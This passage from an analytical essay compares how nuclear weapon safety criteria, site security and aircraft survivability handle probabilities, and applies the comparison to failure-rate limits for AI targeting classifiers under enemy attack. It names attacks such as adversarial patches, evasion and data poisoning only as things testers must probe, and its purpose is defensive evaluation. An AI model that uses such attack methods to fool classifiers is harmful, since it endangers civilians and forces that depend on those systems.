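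Military planners had also tried to work out what risk the public would tolerate. One study assumed that people would accept accidents about as often as major earthquakes. It recommended a limit of one accidental nuclear explosion in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs, and one in 125 years for the smaller atomic bombs. Another study gave any one weapon in storage a one in 10 million chance of exploding in its lifetime. For weapons loaded on aircraft, its figures for an explosion within a decade were one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100% for an atomic bomb.

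By the late 1960s, according to Weaver, government agencies were calculating the risk from weapon accidents in two ways. Some assumed that an accident had happened and estimated the chance that it would cause a nuclear explosion. Others also multiplied by the chance of the accident, as the merged figure does. If a bomb had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, and an accident had a one in a million chance of causing a nuclear explosion, one agency could report a risk of 10⁻⁶ and another 10⁻⁹ for the same bomb. It was also often unclear whether a number referred to one weapon or all weapons, or to a year or a lifetime. Because of these inconsistencies, nobody could be sure which designs met the requirements.

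Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, settled the matter in a letter of March 1968. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, quotes its two main limits on the probability that malfunctioning components cause a nuclear explosion before the weapon receives its first arming signal:

- in normal conditions, 1 in 10⁹ per weapon lifetime
- in abnormal conditions, 1 in 10⁶ per accident or exposure

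Conditions are normal if the weapon should still be fully reliable in them. Abnormal conditions include a fuel fire, a lightning strike or a fall into the sea. A separate document for each type of weapon describes the normal and abnormal conditions it may meet between the stockpile and the target. Walske added another conditional limit. If the conventional explosives go off at a single point, as they might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear explosion must be below one in a million.

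None of these limits includes the chance of an accident, as Elise Rowan confirms in her chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015). Walske had sided with the agencies that assumed the accident. The total risk still depends on how often accidents happen, however. If a is the chance that a weapon has an accident during its life, a design that just meets both main limits has a lifetime risk of about

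10⁻⁹ + a × 10⁻⁶

| Chance of an accident in a weapon's life | Normal part, per billion | Accident part, per billion | Total, per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 100 | 101 |

The two parts are equal when a is 1 in 1,000. The limits would therefore suit an official who expected about one weapon in 1,000 to have an accident and wanted both dangers to contribute equally, although the letter does not give this reason. With the munition thresholds in the earlier example (0.002 for the natural failure rate and 0.1 for the failure rate under attack), the two parts contribute equally to the merged figure when the enemy attacks about 2% of engagements.

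Suppose a country has 10,000 weapons that just meet the limits, and a, the chance that a given weapon is in an accident during its life, is 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one accidental nuclear explosion over the life of the stockpile is then about 1 in 50,000. If the air force keeps more armed bombers in the air and a rises to 1 in 100, the chance of an explosion rises to about 1 in 9,000, even though every weapon still meets the limits.

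This is a weakness if officials look only at the criteria, but it also assigns each part of the risk to the people who can change it. Engineers can lower the chance that a crash causes a nuclear explosion, while commanders decide how often armed bombers fly. In January 1968, a B-52 with four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland. The United States ended its airborne alert the next day, which lowered a without any change to the weapons.

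### Safety by design

Accident counts could not show that a weapon met Walske's limit of one in a million. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, reports 32 American accidents, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. If each accident counts as one independent trial, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the chance of an explosion at about 9% per accident, more than 90,000 times Walske's limit. The evidence is weaker than this calculation implies, because many of the early accidents involved bombs without their cores.

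Deliberate tests could not show that the failure rate was below one in a million, because by the rule of three that would take about three million test accidents without a failure for 95% confidence. Wolfgang points out that even tens or hundreds of thousands of test parts would be far more than the factories would ever make for the weapons themselves. Donnell argues that no number of destructive tests would be enough, because nobody can list all the possible accidents. Random testing of a classifier has the same problem when the enemy picks the image.

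Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, where Weaver, Wolfgang and Donnell all worked, studied how components behaved when they burned or broke. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead came into contact, and impacts forced switches closed. These results contradicted designers' assumptions, such as that soldered joints would come apart in a fire and break the circuit. The engineers filled a room with burned circuit boards to show managers and visiting defence officials.

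Within two years they had a new approach, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, which rests on three principles:

- **Isolation.** Barriers keep electricity and other energy away from the parts that a nuclear explosion requires.
- **Incompatibility.** The signal that opens the barrier is a complex pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. The switch that receives it, called a strong link, locks permanently in the safe position if the pattern is wrong. The weapon does not store the pattern, so the crew has to send it.
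- **Inoperability.** An essential part, called a weak link, fails for good before the barriers do.

Wolfgang compares the weak link to the small tube in a ceiling sprinkler, which melts long before the steel around it. If a warhead's barriers fail at 900°C and its weak link at 300°C, a fire hot enough to break through the barriers will already have disabled the warhead, provided the heat reaches both parts. The engineers do not need to know what started the fire or how long it burned. Donnell calls this "assured safety", meaning that the weapon is safe in any accident, including those its designers did not think of.

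The argument resembles the traffic-sign proof by Saxena and colleagues, but relies on melting points instead of the theorem. That proof held for only 60% of the images, whereas nuclear engineers could redesign the weapon until their argument worked.

The engineers get from physical principles to one in a million by multiplying the failure rates of two safety subsystems, each about one in 1,000. As with the two reactor channels at Sizewell B, this multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as designs grow more complex. If 1% of the first subsystem's failures come from something that also defeats the second, the pair fails about 11 times in a million, or 11 times the limit.

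Weapons that missed the limit could also stay in service. In 1990, more than 20 years after the engineers first recommended the new approach, only half of the American stockpile used it. The changes were expensive, and the armed forces worried that each added safety switch could stop a weapon from working in war. The government adopted the approach mainly by introducing new designs and retiring old ones. An authority that limits a classifier's failure rate under attack will have to decide whether the limit applies to munitions already in use.

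### Accidents do not choose

Walske's criteria are the clearest precedent for separate limits, but they concern accidents. Whether a fire reaches a bomb does not depend on how weak the bomb is. Making a warhead safer does not change how often aircraft crash, so the chance of an accident, a, stays the same. By contrast, when a munition becomes harder to fool, the chance of an attack on it can fall, or the enemy can change its method.

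The principle of incompatibility shows the difference between accidental failure and deliberate attack. If the arming pattern has 24 pulses, each in one of two forms, random electrical noise would match it about once in 17 million attempts, but someone who had stolen the pattern would need only one attempt.

Donnell writes that nuclear engineers should assume fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity all happen in one accident, either together or in the worst possible order. This assumption brings the accident claim closer to a worst-case claim. But the Pentagon's safety manual, which Rowan quotes, says engineers may not have tested such combinations extensively.

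American officials use other methods for deliberate acts. According to Donnell, the design requirements for preventing deliberate unauthorised use are qualitative, while those for accidents include Walske's numbers. Rowan describes a separate "unauthorized launch analysis", in which analysts look for ways that people could get round a weapon's safeguards. The results may be qualitative or quantitative, and the government has not published how officials use them or what standard they apply. The nuclear precedent therefore supports separate limits for normal conditions and accidents, but includes no public example of a numerical limit for deliberate acts by an enemy.

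Rowan is also concerned that the laboratories and departments that assess the weapons' safety every year have an interest in finding the risk low, because they build and keep the weapons. Walske left out the chance of an accident, so these assessors have one fewer estimate to bias in their own favour.

### Guarding nuclear sites

An authority that protects a site can define a threat that the guards must be able to defeat, often called a design basis threat. The authority might bound the adversary by specifying the number of attackers, their weapons and whether they have inside help. The claim that the guards will stop such an attack is conditional on the attack taking place, so nobody has to estimate how likely it is.

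The US Congress asked whether probabilistic risk assessment could improve security at the sites that hold American nuclear weapons and material. In this method, analysts list the ways that things can go wrong and estimate the likelihood and consequences of each. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) advised against using it to design security "at this time", mainly because there was no comprehensive basis for defining the strategies an attacker might use or the attacker's chance of success with each.

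That reason applies to w at least as much as to q. Suppose the guards at a site would fail to stop the stated attack 5% of the time (w), and analysts put the chance of any attack at one in 1,000 a year (q). The product is one in 20,000 a year. If the attackers use a method the analysts didn't list and succeed half the time, the real risk is ten times higher, and a better estimate of q won't reveal the error. But the same omission would also undermine a threshold, because the site would have passed a test against the wrong attack.

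Most of the committee's recommendations were therefore about describing the enemy better. It wanted planners to:

- consider a wide range of capabilities, strategies and tactics
- use creative methods to think of new scenarios
- work out what an attacker might be trying to achieve
- keep track of the information an attacker could obtain about each site

It also wanted the Department of Energy, which owns the sites, to develop an overall deterrence strategy. For a munition, the equivalent of tracking information would be knowing whether the enemy has captured a copy.

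The committee still recommended some techniques from probabilistic risk assessment for finding weaknesses, understanding how safeguards depend on one another, and deciding where to spend limited money. For instance, a diagram of causes may show that two alarms share a power cable, which staff can fix without knowing the chance of an attack.

Stated threats also have drawbacks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Department of Energy expanded its security, and for years the costs grew at rates the committee called unsustainable. The stricter requirements also interfered with the sites' main work. If officials never ask how likely a threat is, they have no obvious reason to plan for ten attackers instead of 20. Choosing ten implies a judgement that 20 are too unlikely to matter, as with the "realistic" attackers in the German railway guideline.

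The committee answered that no risk method could determine how much the security programme should cost. The government had to decide how much risk to accept, partly on non-technical grounds, and the committee asked for a clearer and faster process for making that decision. It also noted that any analysis is only one input to a subjective judgement. Officials can therefore still form a view about q, provided that they treat it as a judgement and do not expect to calculate it.

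### Aircraft under fire

Engineers who study how military aircraft survive in combat multiply probabilities as a matter of routine, and theirs is the strongest case for doing so. Their basic equation is

P(kill) = P(hit) × P(kill given hit)

An aircraft's susceptibility is the chance that it is hit, and its vulnerability is the chance that a hit destroys it. Its chance of survival is 1 minus the product of the two.

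For example, suppose a certain missile hits a certain aircraft 30% of the time, and half of those hits destroy it. The chance that one missile destroys the aircraft is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Better flares that draw missiles away might lower the chance of a hit to 0.2, reducing the result to 0.10. Better protection for the fuel tanks might instead lower the chance that a hit destroys the aircraft to 0.3, reducing the result to 0.09. With both, it would be 0.06. The designers can compare the two improvements directly and consider the price and weight of each. If ten such missiles are fired separately, the original aircraft has about a 20% chance of surviving them all, and the aircraft with both improvements has about a 54% chance.

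Engineers can use the equation because they first fix the scenario by specifying the missile, the distance, the aircraft's height and speed, and the countermeasures it carries. For that same scenario, they can then estimate the chance of a hit from simulations and trials, and the chance that a hit is fatal by firing at real components.

Multiplying the chance of a hit by the chance that a hit is fatal gives the wrong answer if a design change alters both numbers and engineers update only one. Suppose a decoy halves the chance of a hit from 0.3 to 0.15. Engineers who still assume that half of hits are fatal will expect the chance of a kill to fall to 0.075. But if the missiles that get through now tend to strike near the engine, so that 80% of hits are fatal, the true figure is 0.12. The formula for attacks goes wrong in the same way when it keeps an old value after a design change.

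This product does not include the chance that anyone fires a missile. The result, 0.15, is conditional on a shot, so it corresponds to w in the merged figure. To get the risk per flight, a planner must multiply it by the chance of being fired at. If that chance is 2%, the risk is 0.003. A force at war can count the missiles its crews report, but a designer in peacetime has no such count. Aircraft engineers' practice therefore gives good support for breaking w into steps that testers can measure, but much weaker support for multiplying by q.

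The method could help with Design A, the imaginary munition whose w is 0.4. A patch has to be large enough for the camera to resolve, and then it has to mislead the classifier. Suppose 0.4 is the failure rate when the camera resolves the patch, and the camera does so in half of attacked engagements. Then w is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But the enemy chooses the patch's size and position, so the engineers may use 0.5 only if it is an upper limit for whatever the enemy chooses.

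#### From missiles to cyberattack

The equation can be adapted to cyberattack by treating a "hit" as an intruder gaining access to the aircraft's computers and a "kill" as the loss of the aircraft or its mission. The Pentagon has moved its testing in this direction. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from the office that oversees operational testing, lists the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.99* (2024), a manual on "full spectrum" survivability, alongside manuals on software and AI. The AI manual gives cyber survivability and electronic attack as examples of what operational and live-fire tests should cover. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) now sets rules for cyber testing during development (the Department of War is the current administration's name for the Department of Defense).

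It is easier to extend the tests to cyberattacks than to extend the multiplication of probabilities. A missile's chance of hitting changes little from day to day, but an intruder's chance of gaining access can rise suddenly when someone discovers a flaw and fall sharply when the owner repairs it. One software flaw may also expose every aircraft of the same type, so the losses would be linked, like those from a shared exploit in a fleet of munitions.

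The second factor is still easy to test. Engineers can give testers access to the aircraft's computers and see how much damage they can do. The resulting conditional claim does not require an estimate of how often real intruders get in, but it covers only the kinds of access the testers received.

### One probability level for each hazard

The US military's general safety standard pulls towards a single figure. The Pentagon issued MIL-STD-882E in 2012 and amended it in 2023. Under the standard, programme staff list the hazards of a system and give each one a severity and a probability. A matrix then converts the pair into a level of risk. If the harm is catastrophic, which includes any death, the standard's example values lead to these ratings:

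| Probability level | Example range | Risk if the harm is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.1 or more | High |
| Probable | 0.01 to 0.1 | High |
| Occasional | 0.001 to 0.01 | High |
| Remote | 0.000001 to 0.001 | Serious |
| Improbable | Below 0.000001 | Medium |

The rating determines who may accept the risk. Normally, only the head of acquisition for the armed service can accept a high risk. A programme executive officer, who supervises several programmes, can accept a serious one, and the programme's manager can accept a medium one.

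The matrix uses the overall probability of harm and has no separate entry for the probability of harm given an attack. Staff who want to account for an enemy must therefore assume a probability of attack, q, whether or not they state it. Design A has a natural failure rate of up to 0.001, so it rates high whatever the enemy does. Suppose its developers halve that rate to 0.0005 and leave w, the probability of harm given an attack, at 0.4. If q is 0.001, the merged figure is 0.0009 and the risk is serious. If q is 0.002, the figure is 0.0013 and the risk is high. Which official has to sign therefore depends on a difference of one attack in 1,000 engagements, which no intelligence service could reliably detect.

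Staff can also change the result by how they divide up the hazards. If they enter natural errors and patch attacks as separate hazards, the probabilities at q = 0.002 are about 0.0005 and 0.0008. Both count as remote, so each risk is rated serious, but the two combined into one hazard would be rated high.

Taking the attack as given, as Walske did with the accident, does not work well in this matrix either. Designs A, B and C have failure rates under attack (w) of 0.4, 0.05 and 0.09, so all three would rate high. A design would need w below 0.001 to rate lower, which is far lower than current classifiers achieve. The matrix's probability ranges suit hazards whose probability already includes how rarely they arise, so an authority that wants to judge w on its own needs a separate limit for it.

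It is also arguable whether an attack belongs in the matrix at all, because the standard covers unintentional harm. If an enemy uses a pattern to make a munition strike an ambulance, only the enemy, not the crew, intended the result. Two programme offices could reasonably treat the same danger differently, and the one that excluded attacks would report a lower risk.

The standard makes an exception for software because the probability that a software function will fail is hard to determine. Severity and probability therefore cannot be the only basis for judging it. Staff instead grade software by how much control it has and how bad the harm could be, and the grade determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test it. Railway and aviation rules on cyberattack also use grades in place of a probability. The standard requires the most thorough analysis and testing for software that acts autonomously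 and could cause a catastrophe, including analysis of its design and code. Reading a machine-learning component's code reveals little, however, because its behaviour comes from numbers learned from examples.

### Testing AI weapons against an enemy

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has always treated breakdowns and enemy action together. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists that year, listed enemy cyberattacks among the causes of failure, alongside malfunctions and coding errors. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced it, still aims to minimise the "probability and consequences" of failures. Testers must also establish that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The directive sets no maximum failure rate for either breakdowns or enemy action, so reviewers could satisfy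 it with one combined figure, a separate limit for each, or no numbers at all.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives more detailed instructions for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational tests show how a system performs in realistic use, and live-fire tests examine how well it survives attack and destroys targets. Several of the manual's rules are relevant to the natural failure rate. Test data should represent the conditions of actual use, and testers must keep an independent set of data that the developers never see. This set must also include examples unlike the training data, to show whether the system can cope with changing conditions.

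Those unusual examples make the results harder to interpret. Suppose a classifier fails on 0.1% of ordinary scenes and 5% of unusual ones. If unusual scenes make up a quarter of the independent set, the overall failure rate is about 1.3%. If they make up only 1% of scenes in real use, the failure rate there is about 0.15%. The larger number is useful as a warning, but an analyst who needs p has to weight the results by the operational profile.

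Under the manual, evaluations of an AI model by itself *may* include its performance under adversarial attack, but live-fire testing *must* include "counter-AI techniques". These include data poisoning (tampering with training or test data) and evasion (deceiving the system in use, for example with a camouflage patch). Testers must also consider the additional openings for attack created by the system's data, model and sensors.

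Under these rules, the authority for Design A would receive evidence on both p and w, but the manual sets no acceptable failure rate under attack and gives no formula for combining that rate with ordinary failures. It calls for staff to quantify risks "where possible", which allows for cases where nobody can estimate q. It also does not specify how strong test attacks must be, and earlier results showed that a weak attack can make a defenceless classifier look fairly robust. A programme could therefore run every required kind of test and still report a w that a determined enemy would easily exceed.

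For the stage before operational testing, a Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on autonomous systems recommends adversarial testing, quantified risks and assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptable. It also mentions certifications for particular tasks. An authority could use these, for example, to approve Design A against ships at sea but not in a town where an enemy could put patches on ambulances.

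### Which rules apply in late 2026

Several of these texts are due for replacement. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. In July, Just Security described the update as pending, and public reports do not make clear whether the Pentagon has issued it since, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

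The test manual is also likely to change. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that as of March 2026 the Pentagon planned to revise its policies on weapons testing by the end of the year. One reason to revise the AI manual is that it concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. The presidential memorandum, however, directs agencies to make the most advanced commercial models widely available "without delay", and those models are generative. The 2024 rules on testing against attack would not cover a weapon that relied on a generative model.

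The memorandum defines reliability and robustness as separate properties and requires AI systems to have both. Reliability is the ability to perform without failure "under given conditions", which is close to what p measures. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances, including some outside the intended conditions. Those circumstances would include many attacks but also an unexpected sandstorm, so a single measure of robustness could again mix deliberate and natural failures. Elsewhere, the memorandum groups technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks under "AI incident response", which makes sense because a crew whose system has just failed may not know the cause.

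One clause goes much further, requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. Read literally, this would require w to be zero against every possible attack, and no image classifier in the published tests comes near that. The reference to contracts as a means of enforcement suggests that the clause is aimed mainly at suppliers who might switch off or alter their products. A programme office could not use it as an acceptance threshold for camouflage patches.

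The memorandum also ordered defence and intelligence officials to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, which would have been 3 October. The officials may classify the methods, and the White House required publication only "where appropriate". If the methods specify how strong a test attack must be, which the 2024 manual leaves open, programme offices could compare values of w from different developers.
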